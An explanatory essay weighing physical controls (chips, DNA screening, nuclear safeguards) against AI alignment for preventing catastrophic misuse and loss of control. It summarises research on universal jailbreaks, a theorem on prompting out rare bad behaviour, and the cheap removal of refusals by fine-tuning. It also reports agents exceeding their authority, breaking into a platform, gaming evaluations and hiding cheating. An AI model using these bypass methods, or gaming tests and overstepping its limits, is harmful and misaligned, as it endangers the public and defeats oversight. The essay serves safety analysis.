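# Physical Control of Dangerous Technologies and the Limits of AI Alignment

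## What do physical control and alignment each try to do?

Physical control and alignment are two approaches to preventing catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Physical control tries to prevent harm by restricting materials, devices or sites, or by threatening or using force, regardless of what the user or the AI system wants. Alignment tries to make an AI system's aims and conduct accord with what its designers, its users or humanity want. Their advocates disagree about whether restricted chips, inspectors and the threat of force would prevent a catastrophe if AI systems were not aligned, or if nobody could tell whether they were.

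Physical control and alignment both apply to a scenario from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro retell it in *Provably safe systems* (2023). A terrorist group wants to release a deadly virus over a crowded area. The group uses an AI system to design the virus and plan its manufacture, hires a laboratory to make the DNA and assemble the particles, disperses the virus with AI-guided drones, and uses automated social-media accounts to spread its message afterwards.

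Alignment would intervene mainly at the design stage, where the system would decline the group's request for help, perhaps because of refusal training (training that makes a model decline harmful requests). Physical control could intervene almost anywhere. The chips that run the design program might be out of the group's reach, or might run only approved software. The laboratory's DNA synthesiser might stop at a dangerous sequence, and the drones might stay on the ground without clearance. Tegmark and Omohundro propose a check of this sort at every stage, and a large part of the appeal is that one check that holds is enough to stop the attackers. But a check only holds at a chokepoint, meaning a step or supply that a harmful act needs and that few actors control. Screening at one laboratory won't stop the group if a second laboratory will make the DNA without screening it.

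### Intent, knowledge and means

An attack like this requires intent, the knowledge of how to carry it out, and the material means. Deterrence acts on intent by making the expected punishment (its severity multiplied by its probability) outweigh the value the attacker places on success. It therefore does little against people who do not fear the punishment or who think nobody will trace the attack to them. Controls on materials and devices act on means. Alignment determines whether the AI system helps. Most of that help is knowledge, although an AI agent (a system that acts in the world with limited human oversight) could also place orders or steer the drones.

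The three ingredients of an attack are probably not independent. If they were, the probability of an attack would be the product of their three probabilities, and cutting any one of them tenfold would cut the total tenfold. But a good adviser can suggest a way around a missing ingredient, so better knowledge weakens a control on means. A plan that suddenly looks feasible may also tempt people who had never seriously considered an attack. So a control that has stopped badly informed attackers for decades might do worse once attackers have good advice.

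It is unclear how far this has already happened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which a team under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote with guidance from over 100 experts, finds that general-purpose AI systems can provide details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025 several developers added protections to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. But according to the report, it is difficult to assess how much material barriers still constrain novices. This uncertainty is a problem for physical control, because its case against biological weapons rests on those barriers.

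Whether alignment prevents misuse depends on how alignment is defined. A system perfectly aligned with its user would help a terrorist who used it. To prevent misuse, the system has to put the wishes of its designers, or of humanity, above those of its user.

Misuse is harm that a person or state intends and causes with a technology. Loss of control is harm that an AI system causes against the wishes of the people responsible for it. The scheme of intent, knowledge and means fits loss of control poorly. No person intends the harm, so there is no attacker to deter, though a government can still threaten developers who take reckless risks. The system already has the knowledge, and its means are whatever its operators connected it to and whatever it can obtain through those connections. Alignment removes the source of this harm, whereas against misuse it only withholds assistance. Physical control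 has to hold against the system itself, which may be a much more capable opponent than a terrorist group.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also separates loss of control from misuse, listing the first under malfunctions and the second under malicious use. It defines loss of control more narrowly, as systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. If an agent wiped a hospital's records against its operators' wishes and they then switched it off, that would meet the broad definition but not the narrow one. On evidence from before December 2025, the report judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for the narrow kind, though such judgements date quickly. It also found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

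Some cases involve both intended and unintended harm. A state that rushes to build a very powerful system to dominate its rivals intends to harm them, and may also cause harm it did not intend.

### How an AI system is made and used

Where physical control and alignment can be applied depends on how developers build AI systems. Today's general-purpose models come from deep learning, in which a program learns from examples instead of following hand-written instructions. The program is a network of simple processing units, and each connection between them has a numerical strength called a weight. During training, the network produces an output, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. This repeats over billions or trillions of examples until the weights encode a great deal about the language, images or other content in the data.

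The first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The chips sit in data centres, large buildings that supply them with power, cooling and fast connections. The processing power used to train or run a system is usually called compute, and the total for a training run is measured in FLOPs, each of which is a single arithmetic operation. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Because this work needs so much special hardware in one place, it is likely to be about as good a target for physical control as any software activity will ever be.

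Post-training comes next and needs less compute but more human labour. Developers train the model further on selected examples, reward outputs that people prefer and penalise the others. Much practical alignment work, including refusal training, happens at this stage. Developers then build the model into a larger system, with filters that block harmful inputs or outputs and software that lets the model plan and use tools.

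Training produces a file of weights. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model, in as many copies as the chips allow, and one copy needs only a tiny fraction of the hardware that training took. Controlling chips therefore restricts making a model much more than using one. Two recent developments affect this control in opposite ways. Reasoning systems, which generate long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, need more compute to run, so whoever controls the chips also has some control over use. Distillation weakens control because developers can train a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", so some of what an expensive training run achieved can leave the data centre in the teacher's answers. The same report puts the cost of fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, on another model's outputs at roughly $10,000. That figure excludes pre-training,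 so it does not show that anyone can build a leading model for that sum.

Developers also choose how to release a model. In a closed release, the weights stay on the developer's servers and users reach the model through a website or programming interface, so the developer can watch for abuse and cut people off. In an open-weight release, anyone can download, run and alter the weights. This weakens both physical control and alignment. The developer cannot recall the weights, users can run the model where nobody is monitoring it, and they can more easily remove its protections, including the training that made it decline harmful requests. The remaining controls are those on chips and on the materials an attack needs.

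### Capability control and motivation selection

The comparison between restraining a system and shaping its aims goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), or at least most people first met it there. Bostrom was writing about AI far beyond human ability, and he divided the problem of controlling it in two. The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 13* explains that the first part is the familiar problem of a sponsor getting employees to do what the sponsor wants, and the second is the developer getting the AI to do what the developer wants. For the second problem, Bostrom thought it unsafe to rely on observing the system's behavior, which left two families of methods, restraining the system and shaping its aims.

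Capability control limits what the system can do. Its forms include:

- boxing, which minimises contact between the system and the outside world;
- incentives, which arrange the system's surroundings so that cooperation serves its goals;
- stunting, which limits the system's faculties or its information;
- tripwires, which test the system without its knowledge and shut it down if it crosses a boundary.

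Motivation selection shapes what the system aims at. John Danaher's *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014) describes four ways to do this and finds problems with each. Programmers could write the rules in directly, but a machine that follows orders literally might put everyone into an artificial coma if told to let no human come to harm. They could build a system with limited goals, such as one that only answers questions, but even that might seize vast resources to be sure of its answers. They could give the system a procedure for working out what people would want after long reflection, or they could start with a mind whose motives are already good and make it more intelligent.

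The two terms are slightly older than the book. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines ways to control a question-answering AI, and a companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, sorts them into capability control, motivational control, and checks meant to catch misbehaviour early. The companion paper divides capability control into physical methods, such as sealing the AI in a room and giving it no mechanical limbs, and "epistemic" methods, which limit the information going in and out.

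Capability control and physical control overlap but are not the same thing. Rationing a system's information is capability control and need not be physical. Refusing to sell a terrorist a DNA synthesiser is physical control, but it limits a person's capabilities, not an AI's. Bostrom's distinction concerns the problem between a developer and its AI, and so loss of control. The present dispute stretches it to cover people who misuse AI systems that do exactly what those people want.

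The companion paper favors motivational control over physical confinement, arguing that a complete solution to motivational control would solve the whole problem of the question-answering AI, while a physically confined system could still talk its way out. But it also recommends confinement as one layer among several. The argument is from first principles about a hypothetical machine and is not based on experiments, but it explains why so many people who began from Bostrom's framework treat alignment as the main task and restraint as support.

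### Replace, complement or buy time

Three claims about physical control are in circulation, and people who defend one of them often find themselves answering objections to another.

The boldest claim is that physical control can replace alignment. Tegmark and Omohundro come closest to making it. They call current alignment work valuable but "inadequate for human safety", partly because malicious users can get hold of open models. They propose hardware that runs a program only if it comes with a mathematical proof that it meets a written specification. The scheme relies on proofs being quick to check even when they are hard to find. Finding one can mean searching a space that grows exponentially with the proof's length, but a checker for one widely used proof system takes 300 lines of code. A small, trusted checker could therefore govern a machine far more capable than itself, whatever that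 machine's goals. The blogger JM, in *Provably Safe Systems*, contrasts proving that an AI does nothing bad with building one that has no bad goals. JM's main objection is that someone has to define "bad" formally and completely. Tegmark and Omohundro leave that step to humans with AI assistance, and propose starting with easier specifications, such as that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials.

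A more modest claim is that physical control complements alignment. Each catches some failures that the other misses, so a regime with both is safer than one with only one of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly argues for layering several protections within AI systems because each has gaps. The argument is sound as long as the layers do not fail together. If a clever enough system could defeat the filter, the monitor and the lock by the same means, using all three would add little protection over using one.

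The remaining claim is that physical control gives researchers more time to work on alignment. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes for himself, defends a version of this under the name "capability restraint". He argues that making AI safe takes time, and that developers who don't have enough of it at each stage will build the next generation before they know how to keep it safe. Frontier AI depends on large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments a point at which they can restrict it. But Carlsmith opposes abandoning alignment research to campaign only for restraint. The reading-group summary of Bostrom says that boxes and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence, and that someone less careful will eventually build an unconstrained one. It adds that this may be too pessimistic, since a constrained system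 might be useful enough to help reach a safer position.

Buying time only works if rivals wait too, and Carlsmith gives a simple model in which they could do so without being forced. Suppose the risk of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is racing, you do better to race. If the rival is waiting, racing raises the risk by 40 percentage points, and the advantage of winning may well not be worth that. In that case, it is stable for both countries to race or for both to wait, and their problem is to settle on waiting. The numbers are only illustrations, and Carlsmith adds that a government which does not believe in the danger will race whatever the others do. Shared interest would not restrain that government, but denying it chips or threatening force might.

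In the strict sense, physical control works "alone" only if it prevents the harm without relying on treaties, norms, loyal staff or the system's own restraint. Inspectors can normally enter a foreign site because a treaty allows it. Norms discourage scientists from publishing recipes, and a vault is secure only if the people who hold the keys are trustworthy. If a limit on chips holds only because the model running on them never tries to get round it, the limit depends partly on alignment.

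By this standard, even Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal does not work alone. It doesn't need a well-disposed AI, but it does need global industry standards, a legal mandate on the makers of powerful hardware, and a society that has agreed on what counts as safe. JM thinks the core of the proposal is probably the best hope. But JM also asks which humans would do the final vetting and how they would persuade everyone else, and considers the task practically impossible.

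The strict standard is harsh, since even physical measures depend on people to install them. A defender of physical control could fairly reply that nobody meant "alone" so literally, only that physical measures can provide most of the protection. That weaker claim is more plausible, and testing it means looking at regimes that have existed and working out which of their parts prevented the harm.

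## What can alignment do about misuse, and where does it stop?

Companies that run general-purpose AI systems try to prevent misuse almost entirely with software, mainly refusal training and filters. Physical control has to deal with whatever gets past these safeguards, so how often the safeguards fail matters to both sides of the dispute.

### Refusals and filters

In refusal training, developers reward the model for declining example harmful requests until it also declines similar new ones. This mostly changes how the model responds. The knowledge it learned in pre-training seems to stay in the weights, which matters once someone else has them.

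Filters are separate programs, often small AI models themselves. They don't change the main model's aims, so they count as alignment only in the loose sense that the system as a whole behaves as its developer wants. OpenAI used both kinds of protection when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*, the company built the model to refuse advanced cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI says it also strengthened its protections against attempts to get around these refusals and improved its ability to monitor misuse.

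The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, provides good public evidence on how well such measures withstand attacks. The institute, a government body, has studied more than 30 leading systems. Its staff pose as attackers and look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests it should decline. They found a universal jailbreak, which works across a range of malicious requests, for every system they tested. The jailbroken systems answered about as accurately as comparable models with no protections.

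The effort needed for a jailbreak did increase. For one leading system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness. For another, released six months later, the experts needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new attack. The institute attributes this roughly fortyfold increase in time to extra layers of protection such as real-time monitoring and faster repair of known jailbreaks.

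The improvement is real, but seven hours is still only one working day for a specialist. The comparison also covers only two systems and one kind of request, biological misuse, which companies guard against more heavily than almost anything else. Elsewhere, the UK AI Security Institute found that some recent systems could be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks. More capable models were not noticeably harder to attack. Across the models in one public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in robustness. The work a company had put into its defences seemed to matter more, so a model's protections depend a good deal on the company's priorities.

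The timings measure whether a model complies, not whether its answer is correct or whether a novice could use it. Still, the answers probably help novices somewhat. In another of the institute's studies, people without a scientific background wrote instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory, some with leading AI models and some with only the internet. The group with AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing feasible instructions (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), though people who can write feasible instructions may not be able to carry them out.

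### Who is asking, and for what?

To refuse malicious users, a model has to follow its developer's policy instead of their wishes, but good and bad users often ask for the same thing. A virologist working on a vaccine and a terrorist working on a weapon may both want to know why a virus won't grow in their cells. Because the model usually cannot check who is asking, a policy strict enough to stop the terrorist will also turn away the virologist.

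This trade-off is milder for requests with few innocent uses, which the UK AI Security Institute suggests may be easier to defend against. It is worse in cybersecurity, because finding a flaw in a program is the first step towards both repairing it and exploiting it. A company could give sensitive help only to users it has vetted. That may well work, but the protection would then depend on the vetting and the honesty of the people who pass it, as well as on the model's own judgement.

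Alignment also does nothing to stop a malicious developer. If a government trains a model to help it attack its neighbours, and the model does so, the training has worked as intended.

Even a well-chosen policy has trouble preventing harm when a large project is split into small tasks, because a model that helps with each task may never receive a request that its policy forbids. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) allow for this when they estimate what an attacker could get from o3, one of the company's closed models. They test a version of o3 with no refusals, on the grounds that this is the most an attacker could obtain by jailbreaking the model or by splitting harmful questions into safe ones. The estimate is an upper bound, so it does not show how close an attacker would actually get.

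Splitting up a project also takes some expertise, because the attacker has to know what the pieces are and how they fit together. Novices often lack that knowledge, so this weakness probably helps trained people more than amateurs. Better refusals seem unlikely to fix it, since a model that declined every question that could conceivably help a weapons project would have to decline most biology questions. A provider can look for suspicious patterns across a customer's whole history, but only in the part of the project that it sees.

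### A theorem about rare behaviours

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that more training won't get rid of jailbreaks as long as it only makes a bad behaviour rare.

They begin by giving every sentence a score for some behaviour, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). A model's score is the average over the sentences it produces. They then treat the model, meaning the probabilities $P$ that it assigns to pieces of text, as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

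$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+$$

The number $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad component before anybody has typed a prompt. Successful alignment makes it small. The theorem has the following assumptions:

- $\alpha$ is greater than zero;
- the bad component stays bad after any prompt, with an average score no higher than some negative number $\gamma$;
- the components stay distinguishable, so that however much text the bad component has already produced, its next sentence differs from what the good component would produce by more than a fixed amount $\beta$ on average. The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities.

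Given these assumptions, for any small margin $\epsilon$ there is a prompt that pushes the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$. The number of sentences it needs is at most about

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

The reason is essentially Bayes' rule. A language model continues a text according to what has come before, so a sentence that the bad component is much more likely to produce than the good one is evidence for the bad component. Each such sentence multiplies the odds of the bad component by roughly $e^{\beta}$. The odds therefore grow exponentially with the length of the prompt, and the bad component soon dominates even if its starting weight is tiny.

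For example, if $\alpha$ is about two in a billion (so that $\log(1/\alpha)$ is 20), $\beta = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives about 2.4 sentences. Making the bad component another thousand times rarer adds only 0.7 of a sentence. The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimate for Meta's Llama models, which are 18 to 30 for $\log(1/\alpha)$ and 5 to 20 for $\beta$. They also prove that sampling $n$ answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds only $\log n$ inside the brackets. With some further assumptions, a fixed instruction to behave well, placed before the user's text, lengthens the necessary prompt in proportion to the instruction's length.

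The theorem doesn't cover behaviour that training has removed completely, because $\alpha$ is then zero. Its most important assumption is distinguishability. Any model can be written as a mixture of two components, but nothing guarantees that they stay a fixed distance apart as the text gets longer. Wolf and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 models, on behaviours such as agreeableness and opposition to immigration. Since nobody can extract the true components from a model, they used stand-ins. A few sentences were enough to bring out the behaviour, roughly as the theory predicted.

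But the theorem concerns the tone or content of the next sentence. It doesn't imply that a model that can be made to write a disagreeable sentence has the dangerous knowledge needed to write correct laboratory instructions. It also covers only a model with fixed weights that receives the whole prompt, so it doesn't apply when a company limits the length of prompts, blocks suspicious ones or closes the accounts of people who send them. The UK AI Security Institute's tests are better evidence that jailbreaks exist, but the theorem offers a plausible explanation of why making bad behaviour rarer has not been enough to end them.

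### Removing refusals from the weights

Once a model's weights are public or stolen, only its training is left to prevent misuse, and anyone who has the weights can change that too.

Wallace and colleagues argue that a serious attacker will alter an open-weight model before using it. They therefore object to developers' earlier practice of estimating the danger by measuring how often the released model declines harmful requests. Before OpenAI released their open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in 2025, they trained a near-final version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and in cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a budget of perhaps millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

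Further training cut the model's refusal rate for unsafe requests to nearly 0%, and with a little tuning its general abilities stayed intact. On one set of long-form biology questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model did better than human experts. The altered model was still worse than the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that weakness.

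The altered model scored one point higher than o3 on one of the study's own biology tests and lower on the others. In outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and some 3 to 5 points higher than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. The comparison with o3 mattered because OpenAI had already placed o3 below its "High" level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company released gpt-oss after its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach the "High" level in either biology and chemistry or cybersecurity.

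That conclusion did not depend on the refusals. OpenAI argued that the model without them wasn't capable enough to be very dangerous, and that some existing open model did about as well on most of the biology tests. The first reason disappears as models improve. The second sets a weak standard, because a series of releases that each add a little danger can add up to a lot. Wallace and colleagues also point out that they did not give the rival open models the same malicious training, so those models may be more dangerous than they looked. If so, gpt-oss added less to the existing danger, but that danger was greater than the tests showed. OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome, though it published the comparison and used some outside tests.

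Closed models can also be altered this way when companies let customers train them further. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites experiments in which Qi and colleagues (2024) undid the safety training of an open model and a closed one, spending less than $0.20 on the closed one. Gomes concludes that limiting the release of weights deals with only one route to an unprotected model. That seems right, but a company that sells further training can inspect what customers submit and withdraw the service, and nobody can do either once the weights are on someone else's computer.

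### Leaving out the knowledge

If refusals can be removed because the model still has the underlying knowledge, developers could try to keep the model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They searched the training text for terms associated with biological threats. Their stronger filter removed every document with enough of these terms, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. Their milder filter used a small AI model to review some of the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

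To measure the effect, they used a multiple-choice test about weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. So they discarded the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model judges each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not drop.

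They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. Earlier protections had failed within several hundred steps of further training, often far fewer. The filtered models still resisted substantially after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. Further training on harmless text didn't restore the missing knowledge either, though it quickly undid the best of the rival methods.

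This is the most encouraging result for open-weight models, though only relative to a poor record. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that ten thousand steps is not much. Their attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and anybody who can run a hundred steps can probably run many thousands. They suspect that an attacker would have more trouble finding good training material. The fairly harmless dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a dangerous one would presumably take rarer expertise. But nobody has measured how much material an attacker would need.

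The filtered models could also make good use of dangerous information when it was supplied to them, for instance through a search tool. Adding a protection that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text helped, but no combination of protections held against further training and supplied text together. The paper reasonably argues that a person who can find the information with a search tool could read it themselves, so the model adds less. It might still add a good deal for someone who can find the information but not understand it.

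It is unclear how well filtering would work for larger models. The models tested were small, text-only, and weaker than other open models of their size, and the tests covered one subject. A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology. Partial filtering also seems to achieve little. OpenAI had cut several biology-related datasets for gpt-oss by about half, and Wallace and colleagues found no clear loss of biological ability compared with a similar model trained on the full amount. Filtering appears to work for precise facts that occur in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as abusive language. Skill at attacking computers may be difficult to filter out because so much of it is ordinary programming skill.

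In Bostrom's terms, leaving knowledge out of a model is stunting, a form of capability control, and it doesn't depend on the model's aims. So the protection that best survives the release of the weights is neither alignment in the strict sense nor physical control.

### How soon can an attacker do without the protected model?

A model's refusal keeps something from a user only while no comparable model will provide it. O'Brien and colleagues, relying on estimates from 2024, put open-weight models six to twelve months behind closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute, also relying on other people's data, reports that the gap later narrowed to between four and eight months. If a closed model acquired a dangerous ability in January, an open one might have it between May and September. These are measures of general ability from 2025 or earlier, and the lag for biology or hacking could be longer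 or shorter.

An actor with enough money can train its own model and leave the refusals out. At the leading edge only states and large companies can afford this, but the price of any given level of ability has been falling quickly. Gomes gives the example of DeepSeek, which produced R1 under severe American restrictions on chip exports and claimed that it rivalled the leading closed models. DeepSeek is a commercial company with no known plan to attack anybody, but a hostile government with similar engineers could presumably train a comparable model without refusals, and the alignment of everybody else's models would not stop it. Stopping such an actor would require denying it the chips, deterring it, or blocking the attack at a later stage.

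### When training goes wrong

Models may not behave as their developers intended even when nobody interferes, though the discussion so far has assumed that they do. Refusing is a trained behaviour like any other, and developers find out whether the training worked mainly by testing.

OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, described a new test of whether a model exceeds its authority when it faces a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI designed the test after its own agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases when it ran without the protections OpenAI uses in its products, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

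The fall from 48% to zero is impressive, but it is the developer's own result on a test for a failure it already knew about. The 48% came from a model that OpenAI had released to the public only about two months earlier. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the human-feedback training that most chatbots rely on, argues in his Hinton Lectures that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to hide it better. He thinks the available fixes are promising but partial. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but speaks for himself. His main worry is loss of control, but if he is right, the problem matters for misuse too, because a perfect record of refusals in testing could mean that the model will refuse in use, or only that it has learned what testers reward.

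### What are imperfect refusals worth?

Defenders of alignment can reply that it does quite a lot to prevent misuse, because most would-be attackers are not experts with a free day and a training budget. The people who most need an AI system's help are also the least able to get round its protections. The UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would take far longer than its own staff to develop an attack like the seven-hour one. Repeated attempts also give the company more chances to notice. Refusals that stop nine out of ten amateurs would be well worth having even if they never stopped a professional.

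But a novice doesn't have to develop the attack. The 10-minute jailbreak was quick because somebody else had already found the weakness and made it public. The company behind a closed model can fix the weakness once it hears of it, so the novice has to find a jailbreak that still works. Nobody can fix the copies of an open model that are already in circulation, and the novice doesn't need a jailbreak anyway, because, as Wallace and colleagues note, other people have published versions of many open models with the refusals removed. The argument from cost is therefore good for closed models whose owners keep working on their defences. It is much weaker for open-weight models, where the public's main protection is that the models are somewhat less capable.

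The UK AI Security Institute makes a more limited claim, that protections delay misuse. Strong defences on the most capable systems can open a gap between when defenders learn that an ability exists and when malicious people can cheaply use it. The institute refers to this gap as an "adaptation buffer". Defenders could use the time to put the same ability to good use, for example by finding and repairing software flaws before attackers have a comparable tool. They would have to act quickly, because open models are only four to eight months behind the most capable systems.

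## Why did physical control of nuclear weapons work as well as it did?

Nuclear weapons are probably the best case for physical control. Eighty-one years after the first bombs, nine states have them, no terrorist group does as far as anyone knows, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. Guards, inspectors and export controls contributed to this, but so did alliances, treaties and most governments' lack of a strong desire for a bomb. It is hard to tell how much each mattered.

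### The plan of 1946

The first people to study the problem for the American government concluded unanimously that a ban on atomic weapons would give no security if it relied on inspection alone. The five consultants, whom a State Department committee appointed in January 1946, included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the bomb. They gave their conclusion two months later in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). Historians usually call it the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, the official who oversaw it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants.

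Their main reason was rivalry between states. Peaceful and military uses of atomic energy require mostly the same steps, so a country with its own mines and reactors could turn to weapons quickly. Its neighbours could rely only on its promise not to, and would have reason to start secret programmes of their own out of fear. The consultants also doubted that inspectors could cope. They cited an estimate that a single enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors to check on people as well as instruments. Good scientists would not want such dreary work, and inspectors who did no research might not recognise a new type of factory.

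*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* therefore proposed that an international authority should own the dangerous parts of the industry, including uranium mines and the reactors that make plutonium. This would make cheating much easier to recognise. Normally, an inspector who finds a mine has to work out what the uranium is for. Under international ownership, a mine opened by anyone else would be a "red light" whatever its purpose.

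In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a modified version to the United Nations. The Baruch Plan added punishments that no great power could veto, and the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted states to ban the weapons and destroy existing ones before setting up controls. It was also developing its own bomb, and the plan would have required it to stop while the United States still had a monopoly. The Soviet government refused, and the plan failed. International ownership would have relied less on national good faith than anything states have adopted since, but states could have set it up only if they had already trusted each other a good deal.

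### Why fissile material is a chokepoint

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split further atoms. Uranium is the only substance found in nature in any quantity that can sustain this chain reaction. Barnard and colleagues wrote that if people could get atomic energy from clay or iron, protecting against its misuse would be vastly more difficult.

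Uranium from a mine won't make a bomb, because only 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the form that splits easily. Most power stations need about 4%, and weapons need highly enriched uranium, which by definition contains at least 20%. The alternative is plutonium, which forms inside reactor fuel. A reprocessing plant then has to separate it from the intensely radioactive remains. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes producing fissile material as the hardest step in building a weapon.

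For decades, enriching uranium took a very large plant. One early plant used nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit, according to the nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp, quoted in Milan's *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025). Few countries could afford such a plant, and none could easily hide it. So governments that wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had only a few conspicuous places to watch.

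The gas centrifuge, which separates uranium by spinning it as a gas, has changed this. Kemp estimates that by the 1960s a few engineers and a few dozen technicians could have built a centrifuge plant that produced enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would have fitted in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator. Wood and colleagues add that such a plant uses about as much power per square metre as a restaurant, so infrared sensors cannot pick it out. The technology is also dual use, meaning it has both civilian and harmful uses. A plant built to fuel one commercial reactor could make enough material for dozens of weapons a year, and its operators could switch it to weapons production within days.

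The 1946 consultants thought enrichment plants would probably always be huge, but warned that this was "not a law of nature". Bomb-makers still need uranium, but many more states can now enrich it, in buildings that look like any other factory.

### Counting plutonium

In 1957 governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which audits nuclear plants rather than owning them. Its accounting and inspection of nuclear material are called safeguards. Expectations for them were low. According to Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of teaching slides, congressional hearings in 1957 and 1958 established that as much as 10% of nuclear fuel production could easily go unaccounted for even under strict inspection.

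The accounting works like a stock-take in a shop. A plant's operator starts with the opening stock, adds what came in and subtracts what went out. The result should equal what is physically there at the end of the period, and any gap is called "material unaccounted for". The inspectors check some of the measurements themselves, in case the operator has falsified them.

The IAEA aims to detect the loss of one "significant quantity" in time for other countries to react. A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The IAEA defines it as roughly the amount at which the possibility of a state making a bomb can't be ruled out. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, says this is not the minimum that a bomb requires, though people often take it to be. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same,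 it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already short of money.

The deadlines depend on how close the material is to being usable in a weapon. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, gives the goals as one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium.

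At a large plant, measurements are too imprecise to meet these goals. Japan designed its Rokkasho reprocessing plant to separate about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials. At that rate, a measurement uncertainty of 1% would be 80 kg a year, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 1% at reprocessing plants, and Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, found that this expected figure had not improved between 1990 and 2001.

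The smallest loss that such an audit can reliably detect is larger still. Lyman gives the formula

$$E = 3.29\,\sigma A$$

where $\sigma$ is the relative uncertainty and $A$ is the amount of plutonium that passes through between two stock-takes. The number 3.29 comes from two requirements. Inspectors want no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm, so (if the errors follow a bell curve) they can raise the alarm only when the gap exceeds 1.645 times the typical error, here 132 kg. They also want a 95% chance of catching a real loss, so the loss has to exceed that threshold by another 132 kg. The total is about 263 kg, enough for more than 30 bombs. Somebody who took 8 kg would set off the alarm about 6% of the time, compared with 5% if nobody had taken anything.

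Counting more often would help. With a weekly stock-take, only about 154 kg would pass through between counts, and the formula gives a detectable loss of about 5 kg. But Kuperman and colleagues point out that a full stock-take at a large plant takes about a week, so the operator would have to rely on estimates of what is in the pipes. A small, steady theft would also look much like an instrument that always reads slightly low.

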